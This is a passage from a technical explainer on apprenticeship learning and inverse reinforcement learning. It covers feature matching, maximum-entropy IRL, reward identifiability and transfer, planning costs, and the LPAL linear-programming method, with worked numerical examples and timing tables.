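| Middle lane, weights | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees nothing about the learned weights, but they find that the weights generally make intuitive sense. The nice driver's weights penalize collisions and favor the right lane, and the nasty driver's weights reward collisions.

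The weights match the driving styles less well in detail. The nice driver prefers the middle lane to the left, yet the two lanes have almost the same weight. The middle-lane driver's weights penalize the right lane almost twice as much as the left, although the driver never entered either lane, so the demonstration gives no evidence of which is worse.

This difference arises because the algorithm makes each weight proportional to the expert's total for that feature minus the current mix's total. The expert spent no time in either outer lane, so the weights imply that the mix had spent almost twice as much time in the right lane as in the left. The larger penalty on the right lane therefore reflects where the apprentice's earlier policies drove, not the expert's view of that lane.

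The five lane weights in the table are also consistent with this reading, since they add up to zero, within rounding, for all five styles. The car is always in exactly one of the five lanes, so any two drivers' lane shares have the same sum, and the differences between their shares must add up to zero.

Since no true reward existed, Abbeel and Ng could not report how much value the apprentice lost. But if the reward is a weighted sum of these six features and the absolute weights sum to 1, the average loss per step cannot exceed the largest gap in the table, which is 0.042 for the nice style and 0.147 for the nasty one. The nasty apprentice was therefore a fairly rough match, although Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm qualitatively mimicked every style.

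A close match also doesn't show that the learner behaves like the expert in ways the features leave out. A driver who changes lanes every second can spend the same share of time in each lane as one who changes once a minute. If the true reward penalizes lane changes, the two drivers are not equally good.

### Choosing among policies that match

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that Abbeel and Ng offer no rule for choosing among policies with the same feature expectations. Suppose we close the road to C in the example and open one to a new destination D with features (0.5, 0.5). The apprentice can now match the expert by always going to D, by flipping a coin to choose between A and B, or by any combination of the two.

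From the distributions over paths that match the expert's features, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. In the example, it sends a third of the runs to each of A, B and D. This distribution is no more uneven than matching the features requires, but it is not an accurate copy of the expert, who never went to D.

When actions have certain outcomes, the maximum-entropy distribution has the form

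P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) contains the path's feature totals, θ the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. The learner chooses θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient of the log-probability is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, so at the best θ the two match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. The result is a single randomized policy. For random transitions, the 2008 paper uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior.

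The rule also differs from models that assign probabilities to actions one at a time, like the one behind Brown and Niekum's bounds. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. An action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at each junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

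Ziebart et al. (2008) tested their maximum-entropy model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, with 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Given the start and end of 7,403 unseen trips, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model, 75.3% for a maximum-margin planner and 72.4% for the fastest route. These figures measure how well each method predicts routes. They don't show whether the learned weights match the drivers' true weights, which are unknown.

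### An imitator against a classifier

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes Abbeel and Ng's weights as a classifier rather than a reward. In each round, a support vector machine finds a classifier that distinguishes the human expert from every policy the planner has produced so far. The planner then looks for a policy that this classifier labels as the expert. Christiano notes that Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function, but he prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded.

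This reading explains why Eva has to remember old policies. If she compared Hugh only with Arthur's latest policy, the example could go on forever. She would reward the second feature when Arthur used A, so he would switch to B. She would then reward the first feature, and he would switch back to A.

Christiano also describes how the method can fail. For example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the apprentice cannot learn to do. The classifier may then learn to label any player who collects a star as human. An apprentice trained on this rule tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

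Under Abbeel and Ng's assumptions this cannot happen, because the expert acts in the same MDP and the planner can do anything the expert can. Even without those assumptions, the final mix offers some protection that an apprentice lacks if it keeps only its latest policy. If some policy equals the human's score but gets no stars, the mix closest to the human's features is at least as close to them as that policy is.

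Christiano suggests that the human look at the classifier, stop collecting stars, and let the training start again. If the classifier is linear, the human may only need to read its coefficients. This is a sensible use of the weights, since they directly show how the expert still differs from the apprentice.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, Christiano compares Eva to the discriminator in adversarial generative models, which learns to tell generated data from real data. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, also on Arbital, he proposes replacing the support vector machine with neural networks. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, takes a similar approach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) traces both it and a later version of the maximum-entropy method to the same min-max problem,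 in which one side picks a reward and the other picks a policy.

Christiano concludes that the method reproduces every quirk of the expert that the features can measure, which is true of the mixed policy up to the error ε.

### When the environment changes

Abbeel and Ng motivate their approach with the premise that a reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy only specifies actions for the environment it was made for, while a reward allows the apprentice to plan again when the environment changes. The true reward has this advantage, but weights that were good enough to match the expert may not. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* does not learn a reward and returns only a policy.

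Suppose the true weights in the example are (0.5, 0.5) and the road to C is closed, so the expert's coin flip is optimal. An apprentice that starts at A plans once with the weights (−0.71, 0.71), finds B, and returns a mix of the two that is as good as the expert's policy. Then the road to B closes too, and a new destination opens with features (0, 0.2). Half of the old policy's runs now head for a closed road. If the apprentice plans again with its learned weights, it values the new destination at 0.14 and A at −0.71, so it chooses the new destination. The true values are 0.1 and 0.5, so it gets 0.4 less reward than it would at A, even though the same weights had led it to match the expert exactly before the change.

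More demonstrations on the old roads would not have helped. The features of A and B differ by (1, −1), so behavior there depends on the difference between the two weights, not their sum. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If a second environment allows feature differences that no combination of differences in the first can produce, some weights agree with all possible feedback from the first environment but conflict with feedback from the second. The theorem does not establish how often an algorithm will return such weights.

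Larian and colleagues also ran Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method on demonstrations from several environments. When a teacher chose the environments based on the constraints they would reveal, the learned weights produced no loss in small grids the learner had never seen. When the same number of queries was spread at random over the environments, the loss was substantial. The teacher knew the true weights, so the experiment measures how much well-chosen demonstrations can convey, and an ordinary expert would probably convey less.

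### Which rewards behavior can identify

How much the expert's behavior reveals about the weights depends on how the expert makes mistakes. If it always goes to A rather than B, we learn only that the first weight, w₁, is at least as large as the second, w₂. An expert that maximizes reward plus β times the entropy of its choices is more likely to take better actions but not certain to. It chooses A over B with odds of exp((w₁−w₂)/β). If it goes to A in 73% of runs, the odds are about 2.7, so w₁−w₂ is about β.

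For experts of this kind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove exactly which changes to the reward leave behavior the same. There are two kinds, which can also occur together:

- **Changes that no run encounters.** The reward can take any value where the expert has probability zero of going.
- **Potential shaping.** Assign any number ψ(s) to each state and add ψ(s) minus the expected ψ of the next state to the reward. Along a run these additions cancel on average, leaving only ψ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

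With a linear reward, the weights are ambiguous only in directions that produce such changes. In the example, adding the same amount to both weights produces such a change while C is closed, because it raises the values of A and B equally. It no longer does when C opens, because C's features sum to 1.2 and those of A and B sum to 1, so C's value rises more.

A researcher can always remove the ambiguity by adding a rule. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy before moving the reward to a new environment, and its error bounds apply to the reward that this rule selects. In the example, requiring the weights to sum to 1 gives (0.5, 0.5), which makes C the best destination once it opens, while requiring them to sum to −1 gives (−0.5, −0.5), which makes C the worst. The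 coin flip between A and B fits both sets of weights, so choosing either rule means assuming something about what the expert wants.

Demonstrations from different environments can replace the assumption. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the transition model under which the expert performs next. One part of their bound on the loss in a new environment shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other part does not shrink, and it depends on the directions of the weights that none of the available environments reveal. The bound is only an upper limit on the loss, but more demonstrations from the available environments cannot reveal those directions, because the expert behaves the same way in these environments whatever the weights are in those directions.

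They tested this on random problems with 20 states and five actions, training on 100 demonstrations and evaluating on 1,000 unseen transition models. On the more uneven of two sets of training environments, the worst loss was 0.126 for a learner that chose its environments throughout and 0.196 for one that cycled through them in order. A learner that inferred a reward from a single environment lost 0.244, more than the 0.200 for behavior cloning, which copies the expert's actions. So a reward learned in one environment may transfer less well than behavior cloning.

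The most informative environments were sometimes those where the task was impossible. From a set of random mazes, the learner often selected ones with no route to any goal for the expert's demonstrations. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally rewarding.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

These identification results assume that the expert errs in a known way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces this assumption with a given limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit.

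In the three-destination example, two suboptimal demonstrators can be enough to determine the weights exactly. Suppose that all three roads are open, that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and that one demonstrator always goes to A and the other always goes to B. Suppose we also know that both are within 0.1 of optimal. C is worth 0.6 under any such weights, so A and B must each be worth at least 0.5. The weights are therefore exactly (0.5, 0.5), and C is the best destination, although neither demonstrator ever went there.

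Abbeel and Ng's method would average the two demonstrators' feature expectations and match the average with an equal mix of A and B. Maximum entropy would be a worse guide to the reward, because fitting the fact that nobody goes to C would require ever more negative weights on both features.

This inference depends on the limits being right. With a limit of 0.2 for each demonstrator, any first weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is possible, but with a limit of 0.05, no weights are possible. The paper assumes valid limits in its theorems and suggests tuning them when they are unknown.

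The theorems are also weaker than the word "recovery" suggests, because they only bound how far the truly optimal policy can be from optimal under the rewards that remain. A constant reward is never ruled out, since every policy is optimal under it. The paper therefore needs its comparison with a poor baseline to select a reward.

The paper's grid experiment uses the same lenient measure, on which a constant reward would score 0. Each demonstrator knew one of 20 shortcuts. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall, measured under the learned reward, fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For maximum entropy, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

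A second experiment is more convincing because a constant reward has no advantage in it. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned from their work how to score answers. The model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one in 64% of cases when it learned from one demonstrator and 75% when it learned from all five. A constant reward would get 50%, and maximum entropy averaged 32%.

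## Why planning in every iteration is expensive

Whenever the apprentice changes its reward weights, it must solve a new planning problem before it can choose the next weights. In *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021) say this is why inverse reinforcement learning algorithms with strong guarantees take so much computation.

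Each iteration updates the weights, finds a best policy for them, and computes that policy's k feature expectations. The weight update takes only a few operations per feature in the projection algorithm and in MWAL, while the maximum margin algorithm solves a small quadratic program. The other two steps can involve every state of the MDP. The bounds on demonstrations and iterations do not depend on the number of states, so that number affects the total computation only through these two steps.

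### Value iteration

The simplest planning method is value iteration. Let Vₙ(s) be the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect in n steps from state s. Starting from V₀ = 0, the planner adds one step at a time:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) Vₙ(s′),

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. One sweep applies this formula to every state. Each state-action pair requires a sum over |S| possible next states, so a sweep takes about |S|²|A| multiplications.

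As with recordings of finite length, the steps left out contribute at most γⁿ/(1−γ), so the values are within ε of the correct ones after

ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) / ln(1/γ)

sweeps. The worst-case running time that Syed and colleagues give for value iteration is the product of this number and |S|²|A|.

Abbeel and Ng used value iteration on their 128 by 128 grid, which has 16,384 states, four actions and γ = 0.99. Reducing the error to ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible total discounted reward, takes about 229 sweeps. Each sweep takes 1.07 billion multiplications if any state can follow any other, so one planning call takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ multiplications.

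Each tenfold reduction in the error adds only 229 sweeps. Some extra accuracy is necessary, because a policy based on slightly wrong values can pick a slightly worse action at every step, and these losses add up. The standard guarantee that the policy's own value is within 10 of the best requires about 755 sweeps.

On the actual grid, even a failed move only takes the vehicle to a neighboring cell or, at the edge, leaves it where it is. With about five possible next states per action, a sweep takes 327,680 multiplications and a planning call takes about 75 million, over 3,000 times fewer than in the worst case.

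Syed and colleagues used a similar grid in which a failed action sends the vehicle to a random state, so many more states can follow each action. If all states are equally likely after a failure, the planner can still avoid most of the computation by calculating the average value over all states once per sweep and using it for every action.

### Computing the feature expectations

To evaluate a policy, the apprentice can run value iteration without the maximum, using one feature at a time as the reward. Syed and colleagues calculate that this takes k|S|² multiplications per sweep for k features and |S| states. With 64 features and four actions, evaluating the policy this way takes 16 times as many operations as finding it.

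A single calculation can replace the 64 separate ones. The apprentice uses the transition model to compute, from the starting distribution, how likely each state is after one step, two steps and so on. The discounted sum of these probabilities is the occupancy measure, and computing it takes as much computation as evaluating one feature. Syed and colleagues show that all k feature expectations can then be computed with about k|S||A| multiplications, or 4.2 million on this grid.

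### Policy iteration

Another planning method, policy iteration, starts with any policy and computes its value in every state. It then switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats both steps until no action changes. Each round takes more work than a sweep because it evaluates a whole policy, but the method often needs only a few rounds.

In 2008, Syed and colleagues wrote that policy iteration was often faster than value iteration in practice but had no known polynomial bound on its running time. Yinyu Ye has since proved such a bound for a fixed discount factor, in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011). "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however large or precise the rewards and probabilities are.

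If the apprentice needs only a nearly optimal policy, a simpler argument bounds the number of rounds. Each round improves the values at least as much as one sweep of value iteration from the same starting point. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, about 300 rounds are therefore enough to come within 10 of the best policy's value, whatever the number of states.

Ye's result holds only if the discount factor is fixed. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, construct problems with only two actions per state and no randomness in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. The successive policies run through the binary numbers in order. But with N states, the effective horizon in this construction is at least 4ᴺ steps, so it does not show that policy iteration is slow for an apprentice with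 γ = 0.99.

Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI has found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Planning in a discounted MDP is a linear program, so the algorithm also makes planning strongly polynomial for every discount factor. Large problems still take a lot of computation, because a polynomial in the number of states is enormous when there are billions of states.

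### The cost of a whole run

The table assumes value iteration with 229 sweeps and a processor that performs a billion operations per second. Abbeel and Ng plotted 30 iterations on this grid, while the bound for the projection algorithm is 6,400 iterations, ignoring its logarithmic factor.

| Possible next states | Feature expectations | Operations per iteration | 30 iterations | 6,400 iterations |
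|---|---|---|---|---|
| About five | From the occupancy measure | 9.8 × 10⁷ | 3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| About five | One feature at a time | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 38 seconds | 2.3 hours |
| All 16,384 | From the occupancy measure | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 hours | 23 days |
| All 16,384 | One feature at a time | 4.2 × 10¹² | 1.5 days | 310 days |

The implementation affects the amount of computation far more than the number of iterations does. Computation grows by a factor of more than 40,000 from the first row to the last, compared with a factor of about 200 from 30 to 6,400 iterations.

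Both algorithms can stop before using all the time in the last column, which is the most the proof allows for. The projection algorithm stops as soon as it is close enough to the target, and a similar test works for MWAL. For any weights, the best policy's advantage over the expert is at least the game value v*, so the smallest such advantage found so far is an upper limit on v*. The current mix's worst feature gap is a lower limit. Once the two limits are close, more planning can improve the mix only a little.

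The proven number of iterations still matters to anyone who must decide in advance whether a problem can be solved with the computing time available. Without experience of similar problems, they have no reason to expect 30 iterations rather than thousands.

### More variables, many more states

Value iteration needs a finite list of states, but positions and speeds are continuous, so Abbeel and Ng solved a discretized version of their driving problem. Dividing each of d variables into b bins gives bᵈ states. The next table uses 20 bins per variable and keeps the grid's four actions, five next states and 229 sweeps.

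| Variables | States | Time per planning call |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.002 seconds |
| 4 | 160,000 | 0.7 seconds |
| 6 | 64 million | 5 minutes |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 33 hours |

These times are optimistic, because the number of possible next states usually grows too. If each of eight variables can land in either of two bins, an action has 256 possible outcomes instead of five, and a planning call takes about 70 days. Halving the width of the bins would multiply the number of states by 256. Wider bins reduce computation, but they may put a near miss and a collision in the same state.

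A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With 20 bins per variable, it has 1.6 × 10¹⁸ states, too many for even a single sweep.

### Learning in a simulator

For problems of this size, researchers replace exact planning with reinforcement learning. The learner tries actions in a simulator and shifts toward those that bring more reward. It focuses on the states its policies reach, and with a neural network it can generalize from those states to similar ones.

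The overall loop stays the same in maximum-entropy methods, but a training run replaces each planning call. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes an outer loop that adjusts the reward to separate the expert from the learner and an inner loop that trains a policy for that reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) still describes this loop as computationally expensive, especially for tasks with many dimensions.

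A simulator also makes accuracy more expensive. Ambainis and Lim analyze Abbeel and Ng's method with a planner that can ask a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs a number of simulated steps proportional to

|S||A| / (ε²(1−γ)³).

Without the constants, this is 6.6 × 10¹⁰ steps for an error of 1 on the grid and 100 times as many for an error of 0.1. Value iteration with the known model takes about 320 million multiplications for an error of 1 and 400 million for an error of 0.1.

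Ambainis and Lim also give a quantum algorithm, which replaces |S||A| with |S|√|A|. This only halves the product when there are four actions, and the dependence on accuracy and horizon becomes much worse.

The apprentice also has to estimate its own feature expectations from simulated runs, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to these runs as it does to demonstrations. About 225,000 runs per iteration are enough to get all 64 totals within 0.5 of their true values in every one of 30 iterations, with probability 95%. Simulating these runs adds to the computing time but takes none of the expert's time.

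### How planning errors enter the guarantee

For an attainable target, the proof of the projection algorithm's iteration bound uses the inequality p·q ≥ d². Here q points from the current mix to the target, p points from the current mix to the new policy's feature expectations, and d is the length of q. A planner with error ε_P only ensures that p·q ≥ d² − ε_P. Repeating the proof with this weaker inequality shows that after T calls

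d² ≤ ε_P + D²/(T+1),

where D is the diameter of the polytope. About D²/(ε² − ε_P) calls are then enough to reach distance ε. Ambainis and Lim's bound has the same form, with an additional logarithm. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, a planning error of 50 doubles the number of calls from 6,400 to 12,800.

This argument cannot guarantee a distance below √ε_P, however many calls the apprentice makes, so an error of 0.01 may leave a distance of 0.1. The weights shrink as the mix approaches the target, which makes a fixed error larger relative to the reward. Rescaling the weights to length 1 before each call avoids this problem and lowers the limit on the distance to ε_P, or 0.01 in this example.

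Syed and Schapire's theorem also allows for planning errors, but both guarantees require a known bound on the error, which reinforcement learning with neural networks usually doesn't provide.

The apprentice can check the result without knowing how good its planner is. If the final mix of policies has measured feature expectations close to the expert's, its value is close too, even if every planning call was poor. For MWAL, the worst measured feature gap limits how far the mix's value can fall below the expert's. Both checks depend on accurate estimates of the feature expectations, and neither can show whether a better planner would have found a larger advantage over the expert.

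### Computation in place of demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs few demonstrations because it generalizes from them mostly by planning. On the grid, the demonstrations supply 64 averages, while a policy needs an action for each of 16,384 cells. For every cell, including those the expert never entered, the planner uses the transition model to find which action leads toward regions with high reward under the current weights.

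The copying learner in Abbeel and Ng's comparison cannot do this, so it needs demonstrations from each cell. Longer recordings may not help it much, because an expert that reaches a valuable region tends to stay there and revisit the same cells. Abbeel and Ng had to plot results for up to 100,000 demonstrations to compare the methods.

An apprentice that knew the true weights would need only one planning call and no demonstrations. Because the weights are unknown, the algorithms call the planner repeatedly. Each call turns a guess at the weights into a complete policy, and the algorithms use the expert's averages to determine how that policy should change.

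This exchange makes sense when people's time costs more than computing. Villin and colleagues point out that each demonstration can require a skilled human operator, while a laboratory can cheaply change the friction or mass of objects in its environment. For the projection algorithm with an attainable estimate, 1,570 demonstrations are enough. At two minutes each, they would take 52 hours. On the grid, 6,400 iterations take about ten minutes when the apprentice uses the short list of next states and the occupancy measure.

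Running more iterations of the same algorithm saves far fewer demonstrations. In Syed and Schapire's bound, reducing the optimization error from a third of the total to a tenth leaves more room for sampling error, so the sufficient number of demonstrations falls from 14,126 to about 7,750, but the number of planning calls rises elevenfold. Even with unlimited computation, the bound would require about 6,280 demonstrations.

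## Ways to avoid repeated planning

The projection algorithm and MWAL plan again every time the weights change, although the transition model stays the same. Syed and colleagues showed in 2008 that solving a single linear program, which maximizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints, can replace all of these planning calls. They called the method Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL).

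### One linear program

A policy's feature expectations depend on its action probabilities in a complicated way, because early actions affect which states come later. But they are linear in the occupancy measure. If x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s with action a, then

μᵢ = Σ φᵢ(s) x(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

The solver can therefore search over occupancy measures instead of policies, as long as it considers only those that some policy can produce. These are the nonnegative x that satisfy one equation for every state s:

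Σₐ x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′).

The left side counts the visits to s. The right side adds the probability p₀(s) of starting there to the discounted arrivals from all states s′ and actions a′. These equations are the Bellman flow constraints.

LPAL maximizes a number B subject to the flow constraints and one further constraint per feature:

B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s) x(s,a) − μ̂_E,ᵢ.

B is at most the apprentice's smallest advantage over the expert in any feature, so its maximum is the game value v* that MWAL approximates, computed with the estimate μ̂_E. For the 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, the program has 65,537 variables and 16,448 constraints, not counting x ≥ 0. Unlike the game table, it is small enough to write down.

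In the three-destination example, the discounted number of visits to each destination equals the probability of choosing it, written a, b and c. The coin-flipping expert's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5), so the feature constraints are B ≤ a + 0.6c − 0.5 and B ≤ b + 0.6c − 0.5. Adding them gives 2B ≤ a + b + 1.2c − 1, which simplifies to B ≤ 0.1c because a + b + c = 1. B is therefore at most 0.1, and only c = 1 reaches that limit, so solving the linear program once finds the policy that always goes to C.

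If every estimated total is within ε′ of the expert's true total, the apprentice's value is at least V(π_E) + v* − 2ε′. MWAL's bound subtracts a third ε′ for stopping early, but LPAL's does not, because the solver's error can be made negligible. At ε = 10, LPAL therefore needs about 6,280 demonstrations, a number that MWAL's bound approaches only as the number of planning calls grows without limit.

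Adding the negative of every feature makes LPAL imitate the expert by minimizing the largest gap between its policy's feature totals and the expert's estimated totals. This avoids the √k problem that the projection algorithm has when no policy can attain the estimates.

### From a mixed policy to an ordinary one

The solver returns visit counts, and the apprentice needs a policy. Syed and colleagues obtain one by dividing:

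π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ x(s,a).

This policy produces x because both x and the policy's true occupancy measure satisfy the equations obtained by substituting the policy into the flow constraints. These equations imply that the total absolute difference between the two solutions is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the difference must be zero.

The same argument justifies the rule for converting mixed policies. The flow constraints are linear, so a weighted average of occupancy measures also satisfies them, and dividing each state-action entry by the total for its state gives a single policy. The rule applies to the output of MWAL and of both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, and the apprentice then stores one policy instead of hundreds.

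Averaging the policies' action probabilities directly can change how often each action is taken. Suppose one policy reaches a junction in every run and turns left there, while another reaches it in only 10% of runs, at the same step, and turns right. An equal mix of the two turns left in half of all runs. The converted policy reaches the junction in 55% of runs and turns left there with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 91%, so it also turns left in half of all runs. Direct averaging would lower that probability to 50%, and only 27.5% of runs would go left.

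The conversion preserves the expected value of each total but not its variance. For example, a problem might have one state, γ = 0.9, and two actions with rewards 1 and 0. A mixed policy that commits to one action at the start earns 10 in half of the runs and 0 in the rest. The converted policy flips a coin at every step. Both policies average 5, but the conversion reduces the standard deviation from 5 to about 1.1.

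### Timings

Syed and colleagues compared LPAL with three versions of MWAL on grids where a failed move sends the vehicle to a random cell. The versions planned by value iteration, by policy iteration, or by calling a linear-program solver in every iteration. All received the expert's exact feature expectations. The table shows the average number of seconds each algorithm took to reach 95% of the expert's value, over 10 trials on a desktop computer.

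| Grid | Features | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL, linear programs | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 14 | 10 | 90 | 1.6 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 130 | 76 | 121 | 1.9 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

LPAL was the fastest in every test, which one would not have expected from its worst-case bound. Syed and colleagues give the running time of a typical solver as n^3.5 for a problem with n variables and constraints. For the largest grid, that is about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take nearly 300 years at a billion operations per second, but the actual run took ten minutes.

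The version of MWAL that repeatedly calls the solver took over eight hours on the same grid. Syed and colleagues suspect that the cause was the overhead of starting the solver in each iteration.

The paper's reported speedup of two orders of magnitude appears only with many features, and much of it comes from how MWAL evaluated its policies. On the 48 by 48 grid, MWAL with policy iteration took 40 times as long with 36 times as many features, which suggests that it spent nearly all its time computing feature expectations one at a time. MWAL with linear programs computed them all from the occupancy measure, and its time rose by only 42%. If the policy-iteration version had done this too, its speed would probably have been much closer to LPAL's. LPAL sometimes became faster with more features, perhaps because the added constraints made the program easier to solve.

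With 64 features, LPAL was 6.6 times as fast as policy-iteration MWAL on the 24 by 24 grid, but only 2.5 times as fast on the largest grid. Between the last two grids, the number of states quadrupled, while LPAL's time grew by a factor of 7.3 and MWAL's by a factor of 4.8. If these growth rates continued, the two would take about equally long on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid. Syed and colleagues recommend LPAL both for many features and for large state spaces, but their timings support only the first recommendation well.

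However, the comparison favored MWAL, because an apprentice that does not know the true reward cannot tell when it has reached 95% of the expert's value. In practice, it would probably run MWAL for longer.

### Ties between good policies

The grid experts were optimal. With the three driving experts that were each best in only one feature, LPAL did worse than MWAL when averaged over random true weights.

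| Expert's strength | Expert | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

LPAL achieved between 28% and 39% of MWAL's improvement over the expert. Syed and colleagues attribute the difference to how LPAL breaks ties. When several policies are better than the expert's, LPAL does not choose well among them.

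Ties arise, for example, with the fast expert, which drove at top speed, collided 1.1 times per second and left the road 10 times per second. No policy can exceed its speed, so v* is 0. Every policy that matches this speed and does no worse on collisions and off-road driving is therefore an optimal solution of the linear program. The solver returns whichever of these policies it reaches, whether that policy collides once per second or never.

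Syed and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques for robust strategies in games. It would also help to solve a second linear program that maximizes the sum of the features' advantages while keeping each one at or above the B already found. No other policy could then match the solution in every feature and beat it in some. This requires only one more solve, and the guarantee still holds.

### Linear programs too large to write down

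LPAL needs a variable for every state-action pair, so it cannot handle a robot arm with 10¹⁸ states. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, start from the same program but replace its constraints with penalties. Each feature constraint gets a weight wᵢ and each flow constraint a price u(s). In terms of rewards, the problem becomes

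max over x, min over w and u, of Σ (x(s,a) − x_E(s,a)) · [w·φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) u(s′) − u(s)],

where x_E is the expert's occupancy measure. At the solution, w is a set of reward weights for which the apprentice's policy is optimal, and u(s) is the value of state s under that reward.

The weights from MWAL and the projection algorithm lack this property, since the final mix need not be optimal for any of them. Even weights that have it need not be the true ones. In the three-destination example, an expert that always goes to A is optimal whenever the first weight is between 0.6 and 1, and every weighting in that range solves the problem.

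Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid listing the states by writing x and u as weighted sums of a small number of chosen functions. Their algorithm repeatedly samples a few transitions from a simulator and adjusts all the variables slightly, with no planning calls. After N iterations and m demonstrations, the apprentice's loss relative to the expert is at most on the order of 1/√N + 1/√m plus an approximation error. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of chosen functions and does not depend on the number of states.

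The drawback is the approximation error, which neither more iterations nor more demonstrations reduce. The bound multiplies the error of the chosen functions by 2/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in approximating a value function can therefore add 0.2 to the loss, when values lie between −1 and 1. The functions for u must also represent the values of poor policies, unless these functions satisfy an additional condition.

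*Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) addresses the ambiguity of the weights by adding a penalty, multiplied by a constant α, for moving away from an initial guess at the reward. If the guess in the example is (0.5, 0.5) and the expert who goes to A is known to be optimal, the closest consistent weights are (0.6, 0.4).

They also allow a separate unknown reward for every state-action pair, which makes the problem much larger. Their bound on the number of iterations is proportional to the larger of

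α²|S|³|A|²/ε² and |S||A| log(|S||A|)/ε².

On the 128 by 128 grid, |S|³|A|² is about 7 × 10¹³, while |S||A| log(|S||A|) is about 730,000. Each iteration uses only a few samples and small updates, but the prior guess makes the bound very large unless α is tiny.

### One policy update per round

Another approach keeps the alternation between weights and policy but stops planning to the end. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor run the current policy for one episode and then make two small changes:

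- They multiply the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward the action is expected to lead to.
- They lower the reward of state-action pairs that the apprentice visits more often than the expert, and raise it where the expert goes more often.

MWAL's proof relies on the policy being the best reply to the current weights. Here neither side plays a best reply, so the proof instead adds the regret of the policy updates to the regret of the reward updates. Both regrets grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode falls toward zero.

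With H steps per episode, n episodes and m demonstrations, the average loss relative to the expert is at most on the order of

√(H⁴|S|²|A|/n) + √(H³|S||A|/m).

On the 128 by 128 grid with H = 100, it takes about 10¹⁵ episodes and 655 million demonstrations to bring each term down to 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The numbers are this large mainly because the theorem's guarantee covers every bounded reward, with a separate value for each step, state and action, and because the learner does not know the transition model. They are little help in estimating how many episodes and demonstrations the same updates would need with 64 known features.

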